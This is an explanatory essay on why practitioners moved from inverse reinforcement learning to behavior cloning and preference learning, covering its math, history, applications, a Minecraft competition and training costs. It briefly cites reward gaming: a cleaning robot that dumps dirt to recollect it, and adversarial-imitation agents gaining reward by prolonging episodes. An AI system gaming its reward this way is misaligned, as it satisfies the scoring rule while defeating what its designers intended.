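# Why practitioners abandoned inverse reinforcement learning for direct imitation and preference learning

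## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what did it promise?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert at work to infer a reward function, a scoring rule that the expert seems to be trying to maximize. A computer can then use the inferred rule to plan and do the task itself. The method is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a scoring rule written by an engineer and searches for behavior that scores well. For about fifteen years from the early 2000s, IRL was a leading proposal for teaching machines tasks that people find easier to show than to specify, such as driving. Most practitioners have since moved to copying the expert's actions directly or to learning rewards from people's comparisons, though this shift has gone much further in some fields than in others.

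### A drive to the station

Suppose a commuter can take either of two routes to drive to the station every morning. The ring road takes eight minutes and has no turns across oncoming traffic. The High Street takes six minutes but has two such turns.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, here the junction where the car is. An *action* is something the driver can do there, such as turn left, turn right or go straight on. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines which state follows an action. On a road map the next state is nearly certain, but with a level crossing on the High Street it would be a matter of probability. A *policy* gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action ("at the church, turn left"). The *reward function* scores states or actions. If this commuter loses half a point for every minute on the road and a full point for every turn across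 traffic, then minutes and turns are the *reward features*, the measured quantities used to calculate the score. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ at 0.9, a point ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 of a point now. For a drive this short, γ can stay at 1.

Researchers call the whole package a Markov decision process. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity that the agent tries to maximize, the expected return of a policy π, as

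$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t and r is the reward.

Behavior cloning learns a policy without inferring a reward. An engineer records what the commuter did at each junction and uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to predict the action from the state, with no explicit terms for minutes or turns.

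IRL uses the same logs, called demonstrations, to estimate the half point and the full point, then passes these numbers to a route planner. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) argues for this approach with a similar case. A robot that copies an expert's turns across a city can fail at an intersection the expert never visited, while one that has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still choose a route through it.

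A reward can also be learned without any expert driving. The commuter watches two recorded trips and says which was better, and an algorithm fits the reward to many such answers. The person judging does not need to drive well, and the trips can include routes that nobody would choose to demonstrate. Gleave and Toyer note that this takes more mental effort from the person answering. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) put demonstrations and comparisons in one framework, as different kinds of evidence about the same reward function, and add more unusual kinds, such as a person pushing a robot away or switching it off.

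### The problem in symbols

An IRL problem is a Markov decision process with the reward taken out and demonstrations put in. Ramachandran and Amir, whose *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* appeared in 2007, define the task as learning the reward given the dynamics and the expert's behavior. In its strictest form, the task is to find a reward R under which the expert's policy $\pi_E$ does at least as well as every other policy π:

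$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi_E\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t) \,\middle|\, \pi\right] \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

Inverse reinforcement learning needs the environment's dynamics as a given because the evidence in a demonstration lies largely in the alternatives the expert rejected. Without the dynamics, nobody can work out what those alternatives were.

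One problem with the strict form is that many rewards satisfy it, including a reward of zero everywhere. Another is that it doesn't allow for human inconsistency. If the commuter takes the High Street one morning in four, the only rewards that satisfy it are those under which the two routes are equally good.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the inequality with a probability model. They looked for a distribution over whole trajectories (here, complete drives) that reproduces the average feature counts in the demonstrations and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. Where actions have certain outcomes, the answer is

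$$P(\text{trajectory}) = \frac{\exp(\text{total reward of the trajectory})}{Z}$$

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Drives with equal reward are equally likely, and better drives are exponentially more likely. For the commuter, the numbers come out like this:

| Route | Minutes | Turns across traffic | Total reward | exp(total reward) | Probability |
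|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 8 | 0 | −4 | 0.0183 | 73% |
| High Street | 6 | 2 | −5 | 0.0067 | 27% |

Only the one-point gap between the routes matters, so adding ten points to both would change nothing. A two-point gap would raise the chance of choosing the ring road to 88%, and with no gap the two routes would be equally likely. The model therefore describes a driver who usually, but not always, takes the better route.

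Learning works backwards, from logged drives to weights. Suppose the logs show the ring road on nine mornings out of ten. The average logged drive then has 7.8 minutes and 0.2 turns, while the weights above predict 7.46 minutes and 0.54 turns. Ziebart and colleagues show that the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the weights, is the observed counts minus the predicted ones. In this example, the computer slightly lowers the penalty for minutes and raises the penalty for turns, repeating until the predictions match the logs. After each adjustment it must recompute the predicted drives, which amounts to solving a planning problem again. Even a match doesn't identify a unique set of weights, since different weights can produce the same predictions. Penalties of two points a minute and two and a half a turn, for example, would also have predicted the ring road 73% of the time.

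The maximum-entropy model spreads probability over whole routes because dividing it at each junction, as some earlier methods did, can favor one of several equally good routes purely because of where the roads fork. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their opening stretch. Dividing probability at each junction gives 50% to the separate route and 25% to each of the others, while the maximum-entropy model gives each a third. Gleave and Toyer show that the maximum-entropy model is biased toward risky actions when outcomes involve chance, and they recommend a later variant, maximum causal entropy, that removes the bias.

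### From servo systems to taxi drivers

The idea behind inverse reinforcement learning is older than the name. Control engineers in the early 1960s could compute the best controller for a given performance index, their term for the score, but had no principled way to choose the index. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers trying one index after another until the resulting controller looked good. Their report built on a 1964 paper by the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who had asked which performance index, if any, makes a given controller the best. Kalman answered this only for linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic costs. For these systems, a controller is optimal for some index exactly when its feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components.

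Obermayer and Muckler wanted to do this with people. They took published mathematical models of human operators in manual control tasks, assumed that the operators were optimizing something, and tried to calculate what it was. The results were inconclusive, though some trends fitted the assumption. They also saw that the choice of performance index must be restricted, because otherwise even an unstable system can count as "optimal".

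Economists developed a closely related method called structural estimation. They assume that a firm or a household plans ahead sensibly, and estimate from its choices the parameters of whatever it is maximizing. Russell (1998) knew of this work when he brought the problem into machine learning in a three-page paper, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Its bibliography lists Thomas Sargent's 1978 study of labor demand and John Rust's article "Do people behave according to Bellman's principal [sic] of optimality?"

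Two years later came the first algorithms, from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind: acquiring skilled behavior from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimizing. For a finite set of states they characterized every reward that fits a given policy. If $a_1$ stands for the expert's action in each state, and $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

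$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \succeq 0$$

$(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$ is the long-run value of each state if the expert carries on as before. The condition therefore requires that no alternative action lead to states with a higher expected long-run value than the expert's action does. Because the condition is linear in R, a linear program can find rewards that satisfy it. To choose among the many solutions, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the expert's action better than the next-best action by a wide margin, with a penalty on large rewards.

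Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method for producing behavior. Their complaint would have been familiar to the NASA contractors: engineers still adjusted reward functions by hand until the machine did what they wanted. They were able to drive, they wrote, but did not believe they could write down the reward for "driving well". So they assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R = w \cdot \phi$, and looked at the discounted totals of those features that a policy accumulates on average, its feature expectations μ. A policy's value is then just $w \cdot \mu$. If a machine's average drive has nearly the same feature totals as the expert's, the expert's own weights must score the two nearly alike, whatever those weights are:

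$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\| \le \epsilon$$

for any weights of length at most one, once the totals lie within ε of each other. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy and finds the weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection, and looks for new weights under which the expert beats everything collected so far. When the margin drops below ε it stops, and some mixture of the collected policies performs about as well as the expert. Abbeel and Ng are candid that the procedure may never recover the expert's true reward. Their guarantee concerns performance only.

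By 2008, Ziebart and colleagues had fit their model to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, on a road network of over 300,000 segments. On trips held back from training, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

### Five promises

Much of the case for IRL rests on Ng and Russell's claim that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in *Learning from humans* (2018), an explainer in the online AI magazine The Gradient. Abbeel and Ng repeat the words and call the idea a "presupposition" underlying the whole field of reinforcement learning, concluding that learning the reward therefore "seems natural". IRL inherited this idea as an assumption, and it was not yet a finding about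 learned rewards. Together with the other hopes in this literature, it yields five testable claims.

1. Compactness: a short reward can stand in for a long policy. The taxi model described every road segment and turn with 22 feature counts. In Abbeel and Ng's theory, the number of demonstrations that suffices depends on the number of features, and the number of states does not enter at all. The claim fails if a usable reward turns out to need as much data, or as many parameters, as the policy.

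2. Transfer to new situations: if roadworks close the ring road, the commuter's weights still produce a route, and a table of copied turns may not. Gammelli and colleagues extend the hope to robots whose bodies or dynamics differ from the expert's. To test it, change the dynamics, plan again with the learned reward, and compare the result with a cloned policy.

3. Performance beyond the demonstrator: a planner with the commuter's own weights takes the ring road every day and scores −4, while the commuter, who strays on 27% of mornings, averages −4.27. The Gradient expected IRL to help produce policies "beyond human capability". Abbeel and Ng promised only to come close to the expert. A fair test scores both on a measure chosen in advance.

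4. Inspectability: people can read a reward and learn something from it. Ziebart and colleagues converted their learned weights into seconds, and found among other things a fixed cost of 1.4 seconds for each road segment, which penalizes routes made of many short roads. For Ramachandran and Amir, knowing the reward can be the whole point, as when the aim is to find out someone's preferences. What needs checking is whether a person who reads a learned reward can predict the behavior it leads to, or spot a fault before anyone deploys the system.

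5. A basis for aligning AI with human values: objectives written by hand go wrong in ways their writers did not foresee. A stock example is the cleaning robot that earns reward for each bit of dirt it collects, and so does best by dumping the dirt and collecting it again. If a machine can infer what a driver cares about from the driving, perhaps it can infer what people care about from what they do and say, a proposal known as value learning. The Gradient names reasoning about people's values as "perhaps the most human problem of all" and presents IRL as a possible step toward it. The demanding test is whether an inferred reward remains a good guide to what people want once a capable system optimizes it in situations that no demonstration covered.

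## Where was it used, and what replaced it?

Most early applications of inverse reinforcement learning either told robots and vehicles which motions or routes were better or predicted where people would go. In a smaller body of work, the inferred reward was itself the goal. "Abandoned" describes some of these uses much better than others, and the best-known success, a stunt-flying helicopter, may not count as one of these applications.

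### Helicopters, legs and rough ground

Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates and Andrew Ng used recordings of expert flights to teach a radio-controlled helicopter to fly loops, flip and roll in place, and land without engine power. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) names the helicopter as an application that brought IRL significant attention. According to that survey, the researchers learned the pilot's preferences over 24 features and then used reinforcement learning to train the helicopter. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) classifies the same work as behavior cloning. According to this second survey, the researchers aligned several recordings of a maneuver in time, learned a target path from them, and let a controller improve over repeated trials until it could follow that path. Abbeel co-wrote the second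 survey, so its classification deserves some weight, though the two surveys may describe different stages of a long project.

On either account, the flights were a research demonstration, and people still had to choose the features or the form of the path and build the controller. Drone racing is the nearest thing to a successor. A system from the University of Zurich beat human champions in 2023 after learning by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward its designers wrote by hand.

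IRL's contribution is clearer on four-legged robots. Osa and colleagues describe a 2011 project by Zucker and colleagues that treated choosing footholds as a planning problem, with a cost that depends on features of the terrain. The researchers inferred the cost from an expert's demonstrations, and the robot could then plan its steps on different terrain. People still had to design the terrain features and the planner, and each round of learning required simulating the current policy. Most legged robots now learn to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards that engineers write. This fits the advice of Gammelli and colleagues, who suggest reinforcement learning over any kind of imitation where a good simulator makes practice cheap and safe.

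An off-road vehicle needs a map of how costly each patch of ground is to cross, with grass cheap and ditches expensive. Setting those prices by hand is slow. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich proposed a way to learn them in 2006, called maximum margin planning. As Gammelli and colleagues set it out, the method looks for the weights w that solve

$$\min_{w,\,\xi}\ \|w\|^2 + C\xi \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \ \ge\ w \cdot \mu(\pi_j) + m(\pi_E, \pi_j) - \xi$$

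for every alternative policy $\pi_j$ found so far, where μ stands for feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. The expert has to beat each alternative by a margin m, which is larger for alternatives that differ more from what the expert did. The slack term ξ lets the expert fall short, at a price set by C. Without it, imperfect demonstrations can drive the program back to the useless reward of zero everywhere.

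A related method, LEARCH ("learning to search"), used real terrain data, including satellite images, camera pictures and laser scans. It plans a route with the current costs, trains a classifier to distinguish the ground on that route from the ground the demonstrator crossed, adjusts the costs accordingly, and plans again. Osa and colleagues report that it taught planners human-like driving on rough terrain more efficiently than manual programming did. This is probably the best case for IRL as a labor-saving tool, because it automated a tedious job inside a planner that the engineers meant to keep anyway. Off-road vehicles still plan with learned terrain costs, but much of the training data now comes from the vehicles' own sensor readings, such as jolts, instead of from example routes.

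IRL was harder to apply to robot arms. In 2011, Boularias and colleagues recorded 17 human attempts at the ball-in-a-cup game and used IRL to learn the motion successfully in simulation. In 2016, Finn and colleagues taught a two-armed PR2 robot to move dishes and pour water, using a neural network as the cost function. In the same period, Osa and colleagues used cloning to teach a surgical robot to tie knots from 9 to 20 demonstrations, and the robot could adjust its motion in real time as the scene changed. Their survey explains that cloning had the advantage here because it is hard to say which features of a scene matter for handling an object, but often easy to learn the spread of successful motions without knowing those features. IRL on robot arms remained in the laboratory. The prominent approach now is to use a vision-language-action model, a large network that maps camera images and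 an instruction directly to robot actions.

### Predicting where people go

Ziebart and colleagues used their taxi model to recommend routes as well as to predict them, drawing on Pittsburgh cab drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. People chose the road features, such as road type and number of lanes. Routing suits IRL unusually well because the map already provides the dynamics. Routing is also the clearest case of continued use, since Google Maps has adopted the idea on a far larger scale.

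Forecasting pedestrians from video is harder, because a camera gives only a noisy estimate of where someone is. Kitani and colleagues extended the maximum-entropy model to this case in 2012. They kept the exponential form but added the log probability of the noisy observations to the features, so that a path scores well if it is both attractive to the walker and consistent with the video. Other projects on Arora and Doshi's list used recordings of human walks to teach robots to move among people without bumping into them. Doshi and Kenneth Bogert worked on a robot that had to get past a patrol undetected. It watched the patrolling robots, inferred their rewards, and used the result to predict where they would be. The first version ignored the stretches when the patrollers were out of sight, and a later one estimated the missing steps along with the reward.

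Early work on cars was simple. Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had five actions, three for choosing a lane and two for leaving the road on either side, and a single demonstration of 1,200 samples was enough to reproduce a driving style. Arora and Doshi open their survey with a much more ambitious example, a self-driving car that merges onto a busy freeway by modeling the preferences of the driver beside it. One planner trained with IRL eventually drove on public roads in Las Vegas. For forecasting traffic and pedestrians, though, the usual choice is now a neural network trained directly on recorded trajectories.

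Practitioners have used direct imitation even for work that seems well suited to IRL. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a system meant to detect risky lapses of attention in drivers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Its designers trained one network on medicated drivers and another on unmedicated ones, each to predict what the car would do next. The system classifies a new stretch of driving by which network predicts it better, so it doesn't need to infer what the driver wanted.

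### Medicine and the behavioral sciences

Researchers have run IRL on past patients' intensive-care records to estimate what doctors weigh up when they treat sepsis or manage a ventilator, but it has not become a routine way to choose a treatment. They don't know a patient's dynamics well enough to be sure what a different dose would have done, and they can't safely test a learned policy to find out. The records also leave out much of what the doctor saw. Osa and colleagues describe the same problem in robotics. If a person walks around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss, the robot learns to make the detour even when nothing is there. A doctor who withholds a drug because the patient looks frail can mislead an algorithm in the same way. In much of the work on learned treatment policies, researchers specify the reward themselves, typically survival, instead of inferring it.

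In the behavioral sciences, the inferred reward can itself be the finding. Russell suggested in 1998 that IRL could provide models of human and animal behavior. Psychologists, including Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum in 2009, later modeled the way people infer each other's goals as planning in reverse. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis still list models of human and animal learning among the uses of IRL, along with models of opponents in games. Economists use structural estimation for a similar purpose. Behavior cloning can't replace IRL here, because the scientist wants to know the goal behind the behavior. A network could predict perfectly which arm of a maze a rat will enter without showing what the rat is after.

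### A free choice of method

Published papers favor new methods, which makes it hard to find out what practitioners choose when they only want something that works. Two MineRL BASALT competitions, held in 2021 and 2022, offer fairly direct evidence. The organizers set four tasks in the video game Minecraft: find a cave, make a scenic waterfall, pen up animals in a village, and build a village house. They supplied plain English descriptions of the tasks and recordings of people doing them, but no reward function. Entrants could use any method. Human judges watched pairs of videos and picked the better attempt, and a rating system turned their choices into scores.

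| Year | Entry | Main method | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | KAIROS | Hand-built state machine with cloned navigation | 0.67 |
| 2021 | obsidian | IQ-Learn, an IRL method | 0.61 |
| 2021 | NotYourRL | Imitation, after dropping a learned reward model | 0.55 |
| 2021 | Organizers' baseline | Behavior cloning | −0.21 |
| 2022 | GoUp | Scripts, object detectors and a fine-tuned policy | 0.73 |
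| 2022 | UniTeam | Copying actions from the most similar recorded moment | 0.13 |
| 2022 | voggite | Improved behavior cloning | 0.06 |
| 2022 | Organizers' baseline | Behavior cloning | −0.32 |
| 2022 | KAIROS | IQ-Learn plus human preferences | −0.36 |
| 2022 | KABasalt | Reward model learned from preferences | −0.38 |
| 2022 | Two expert humans | | 2.17 and 2.43 |

Scores are relative to the other entries in the same year, so the two years are not comparable.

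The 2021 result was good for IRL. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. KAIROS trained a classifier on about 82,000 labeled images to recognize features such as caves and water, trained a navigation policy by behavioral cloning, and scripted most of the rest. It won largely because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, and its scores on the other three were close to zero. The obsidian team used nearly the same method for each task and beat the baseline on all four.

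The gap between the two teams means little. First and third place were only 0.12 apart, while the rating system's uncertainty was about 0.7 for one team's score on one task, or roughly 0.35 for an average of four tasks if the errors are independent. Rohin Shah, who co-organized the competition, also called the top two comparable in an interview on TalkRL, a reinforcement learning podcast. He described one as an engineering solution and the other as more of a research solution.

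IQ-Learn is an IRL method, but unlike those of the 2000s, it learns a single function, Q, which gives the long-run value of each action in each state. The policy and the reward both follow directly from Q, so one training loop yields both. The reward is an action's value minus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The retrospective describes obsidian as using the policy and gives no sign that the team inspected the reward or planned with it separately. Divyansh Garg, the first author of the paper that introduced IQ-Learn, also co-wrote the retrospective, so obsidian's choice may reflect the inventors' interests more than what an outsider would pick.

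NotYourRL had a more typical problem with learned rewards. Its reward model picked the better of two video clips more than 80% of the time, but training on that reward did not visibly improve the agent. The team submitted the agent trained only by imitation. This was a weak test of preference learning, because the team had run short of time and used automatic labels instead of human judgments, which meant, for instance, that a human's clip always ranked above the agent's.

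In 2022 the organizers moved the contest toward fine-tuning. They released more than 600 hours of demonstrations and a baseline built on VPT, a large network that OpenAI had trained to play Minecraft. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 63 teams took part. None of the top three used IRL. GoUp divided each task into parts that people could script and parts that needed machine learning. UniTeam searched the recordings for the moment most similar to the current one and copied what the human had done next, searching again when the two situations were no longer similar. The voggite team gave extra weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying a bucket to make the waterfall.

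KAIROS returned with an entry much closer to what the competition intended, combining IQ-Learn with human judgments of which video was better. It finished ninth of the eleven ranked teams, just below the cloning baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to learn a reward from preferences, came last. Both teams won research prizes from advisors who liked ambitious ideas even when they scored poorly.

The rules favored simple methods. The organizers retrained the finalists' agents for up to four days on one fairly old graphics card, with at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. That left little room for learning a reward and then training a policy against it. KABasalt also had to make reward-learning libraries work with a large pretrained model that they didn't fit. BASALT is therefore weak evidence of what reward learning could achieve with ample resources. It is better evidence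 of what a team with a deadline and few resources will use, a position many practitioners are in.

### What readers were told to choose

Osa and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the first question to settle in any imitation problem is whether to use behavior cloning or IRL. They suggested asking whether the policy or the reward describes the behavior more compactly. They thought it might well be the reward when the behavior depends on planning far ahead, but said it was often the policy for handling objects. They also warned that IRL tends to add complexity, so readers should first be clear about what they gain by recovering the reward. Their survey spends 71 pages on behavior cloning and 35 on IRL.

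One of their arguments for IRL has weakened since. They wrote that it is unclear how to apply cloning at all when the demonstrations are images with no record of the expert's actions. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis now have a category for such cases, covering 11 of the 31 works they review. One method in it has the agent act at random to learn which actions cause which changes, uses this to guess the expert's missing actions, and then clones them.

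Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call behavior cloning the foundational approach of the deep-learning era. They say interest in IRL has "fluctuated", and they classify only 5 of the 31 works they cover as IRL. They recommend IRL to readers who want to know why an expert acts as they do, or who need a strategy that carries over to changed conditions.

The figure of 5 depends on whether adversarial imitation counts as IRL. In adversarial imitation, a classifier learns to distinguish the policy's behavior from the expert's, and the policy receives reward when the classifier labels its behavior as the expert's. Osa and colleagues placed the best-known method of this type in their IRL chapter, but acknowledged in a footnote that it doesn't recover a reward function. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis exclude such methods from IRL for that reason. Ten of the works they review are adversarial, and counting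 those as IRL would raise the total from 5 to 15, about half the works reviewed.

The published case for IRL has changed much less than the methods people use. The 2026 textbook by Gammelli and colleagues gives cloning and IRL about five pages each. It covers cloning first, praising its simplicity, effectiveness and broad applicability, then presents IRL as the approach that can lead to more general and robust policies. The three IRL algorithms it teaches date from 2004, 2006 and 2008, and its example of IRL's advantage is still the choice of a route across a city.

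### How much was abandoned?

Researchers once relied on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to plan footsteps for legged robots, then more or less gave it up. The same is partly true of off-road driving, although both were research programs, not products. IRL was hardly used outside the laboratory on robot arms or in medicine, so there was little to abandon. People still use it in route planning and the behavioral sciences. The title's claim therefore holds best for robot control, where most researchers who want a working policy now start with another method.

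| Domain | Furthest IRL got | Usual approach by 2026 | Status of IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter aerobatics | Real flights, though the credit is disputed | Reinforcement learning in simulation (racing drones) | Research demonstration |
| Legged robots | Footstep planning on a quadruped | Reinforcement learning in simulation | Displaced |
| Off-road vehicles | Terrain costs from example routes | Terrain costs learned from several kinds of data | Partly displaced |
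| Robot arms | Household tasks on a laboratory robot | Cloning, including vision-language-action models | Never left the laboratory |
| Road routes | Route recommendation, Google Maps | IRL among others | Continues |
| Pedestrians and traffic | Forecasts, and one planner on public roads | Networks trained on recorded trajectories | Largely displaced |
| Treatment decisions | Studies of past hospital records | In research, often hand-written rewards | Never left the laboratory |
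| Behavioral sciences | Inferred goals and preferences as findings | IRL and related methods | Continues |

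## What does planning inside the learning loop cost?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) remained in use on road maps but declined in robotics partly because of how much planning it requires. Classic IRL solves a complete planning problem every time it updates its estimate of the reward, which may happen hundreds of times. That is feasible for route planning, but usually not for a robot that has to find out by trial and error what its actions do.

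### Four billion updates

The classic procedure puts one loop inside another:

1. Guess a reward, for instance by setting every weight to zero.
2. Find the best policy for that reward. This is the inner planning loop.
3. Work out which states that policy visits and add up its reward features.
4. Compare the totals with the expert's, and shift the weights a little toward whatever the expert collects more of.
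5. Return to step 2 with the new weights, and stop when the totals match.

In the maximum-entropy version, as Gleave and Toyer set it out, step 2 runs to completion while step 4 takes a single gradient step.

On a grid of 10,000 squares with 4 possible moves from each, a standard planner repeatedly re-estimates the value of every move from the values of the neighboring squares. Each sweep over the grid takes 40,000 updates. If the values take 200 sweeps to settle, one plan requires 8 million updates, and replanning for each of 500 corrections to the reward requires 4 billion. Behavior cloning on the same grid trains by supervised passes over recorded moves. With 10,000 recorded moves, one pass takes 10,000 updates and a hundred passes take 1 million.

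An ordinary computer can do four billion simple updates in seconds or minutes, so computing time is no reason to give up IRL on a grid. It becomes a problem when there are many more states. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each of these into just ten levels gives 10¹⁴ states. With four actions, a single sweep would take 400 trillion updates, 100,000 times as many as the entire grid problem.

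For some problems, a highly optimized planner or a method for computing controllers directly makes the inner loop efficient, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. The off-road vehicles that learned terrain costs had such a planner. Road routing has one too, although it still takes a great deal of computing on a map the size of Google's.

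### When nobody knows the dynamics

The grid count also depends on having a table of where each move leads. A robot pouring water has no such table, so it has to run reinforcement learning in the inner loop, trying actions and observing the results.

*Efficient Interactive Learning* (Swamy, 2026), a doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the worst case for planning inside the learning loop. An agent that makes H choices in a row, with two options each time, faces 2^H possible outcomes. Twenty choices give about a million outcomes, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. If only one outcome earns any reward, and the agent gets no signal along the way about which one, it may have to try nearly all of them. In classic IRL it may then have to start over, because the next correction to the reward function can move the reward to a different outcome.

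Swamy and his co-authors had proved a version of this in 2023. For some problems, classic IRL needs a number of trials that grows as $|A|^H$, where |A| is the number of available actions, before its shortfall against the expert drops below half of the best achievable score. This is a worst case, and most real tasks are easier. A robot learning to walk, for example, gets a little farther before each fall and can learn from that progress. Still, imitation ought to be easier than reinforcement learning, since somebody has already shown what to do, yet IRL requires solving a reinforcement learning problem many times. Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, call this a "rather strange inversion".

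The thesis concludes that repeated exploration had confined IRL mostly to relatively short tasks with fast and accurate simulators. Swamy is one of IRL's more committed defenders, but this conclusion also helps motivate remedies that Swamy helped invent.

### Shorter planning, more often

An obvious economy is to stop finishing the plan. In the maximum-entropy model the expensive quantity is Z, the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible trajectory. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016), the method behind the PR2 robot that moved dishes and poured water, estimates Z from a sample. The robot's current policy produces some trajectories, and the algorithm divides each one's exponential by the probability q with which the policy produced it:

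$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(\text{total reward of trajectory } i)}{q(\text{trajectory } i)}$$

For the commuter with two routes to the station, the true Z is 0.0183 + 0.0067 = 0.025. A policy that picks each route half the time yields samples of 0.0366 and 0.0135, which average to 0.025. A policy that takes the High Street 99 times in 100 yields 0.0068 almost every time and occasionally 1.83. These samples also average to 0.025 in the long run, but the estimate from a small sample will nearly always be far off. The policy therefore has to change as the reward changes, and guided cost learning improves it a little after each change instead of solving the problem again from scratch. Gleave and Toyer count this among the methods that extended maximum-entropy IRL from small grids to simulated robots with continuous movements.

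Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, went further. Learning a reward first and a policy second, they wrote, "is indirect and can be slow". Their method, GAIL, is the best-known form of adversarial imitation. It trains a classifier D that estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from the learner and not from the expert. Training alternates between two updates. After the learner has acted for a while, the classifier takes a step to increase

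$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log\left(1 - D(s,a)\right)\right]$$

which is highest when D is near 1 on the learner's actions and near 0 on the expert's. Then the policy takes a step to lower log D(s,a). An action that the classifier is 90% sure came from the learner scores −0.11, and one to which it gives only a 10% chance scores −2.30, so the policy drifts toward actions that pass for the expert's. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) specifies the policy step as an update by TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far a policy can move at once, with a bonus for randomness. The learner then acts again, and the cycle repeats. At the ideal end point, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains, the classifier can do no better than guess and outputs 0.5 everywhere.

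GAIL saves a lot of work per round because it never plans to completion for any one reward, but it doesn't escape the worst case. Ren, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even if the classifier hit on the true reward at once and never changed, the policy would still have to find good behavior under that reward, which can mean exploring the whole environment once. In practice the classifier does change. Ren and colleagues tracked a GAIL-style learner over its first 100,000 interactions with several simulated environments. The classifier continually picked up new differences between the learner and the expert, so the reward kept changing even while the learner slowly improved on the current one. This makes training unstable as well as slow.

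*IQ-Learn* (2021) instead merges the two loops by learning only the Q-function, which gives the long-run value of each action. This works because rewards and Q-functions correspond one to one for a fixed policy. Under the maximum-entropy model, each action's probability is proportional to exp(Q), so the policy follows directly from Q without a separate planning step.

Q mixes what the expert wants with how the world responds, so if the demonstrations come from cars whose tires grip differently, one Q-function can't describe them all, though a single reward might. In Ren and colleagues' tests, IQ-Learn did worse than plain cloning on some tasks and trained erratically on others, perhaps because it has to account for the environment's randomness without modeling it. But they were testing a competitor to their own method, and the same algorithm had come second in the 2021 Minecraft contest.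 They also acknowledge that it can do well where the dynamics never vary, as in text generation.

### Half a million agents

In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) tested how much adversarial imitation's success depends on careful settings. They built one program with more than 50 adjustable choices and trained over 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks, which ranged from running on two legs to hammering a nail with a five-fingered hand.

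Some of the largest effects came from details that a paper might not report. Rescaling each input to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often mattered more than the choice of reward formula or reinforcement-learning algorithm. It helped greatly on some tasks and hurt on others. Without regularization to limit overfitting, the classifier needed a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Starting from a cloned policy helped little, because the untrained classifier and value network quickly made the policy worse.

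Orsini and colleagues also found that a good part of what looked like imitation came from rewarding agents for longer episodes. One common formula turns the classifier's output into a reward that is always positive, so an agent can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. In five of the ten tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls over or drops the pen, and longer episodes go with better performance. The always-positive formula did much better than its rivals on those tasks, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for episode length.

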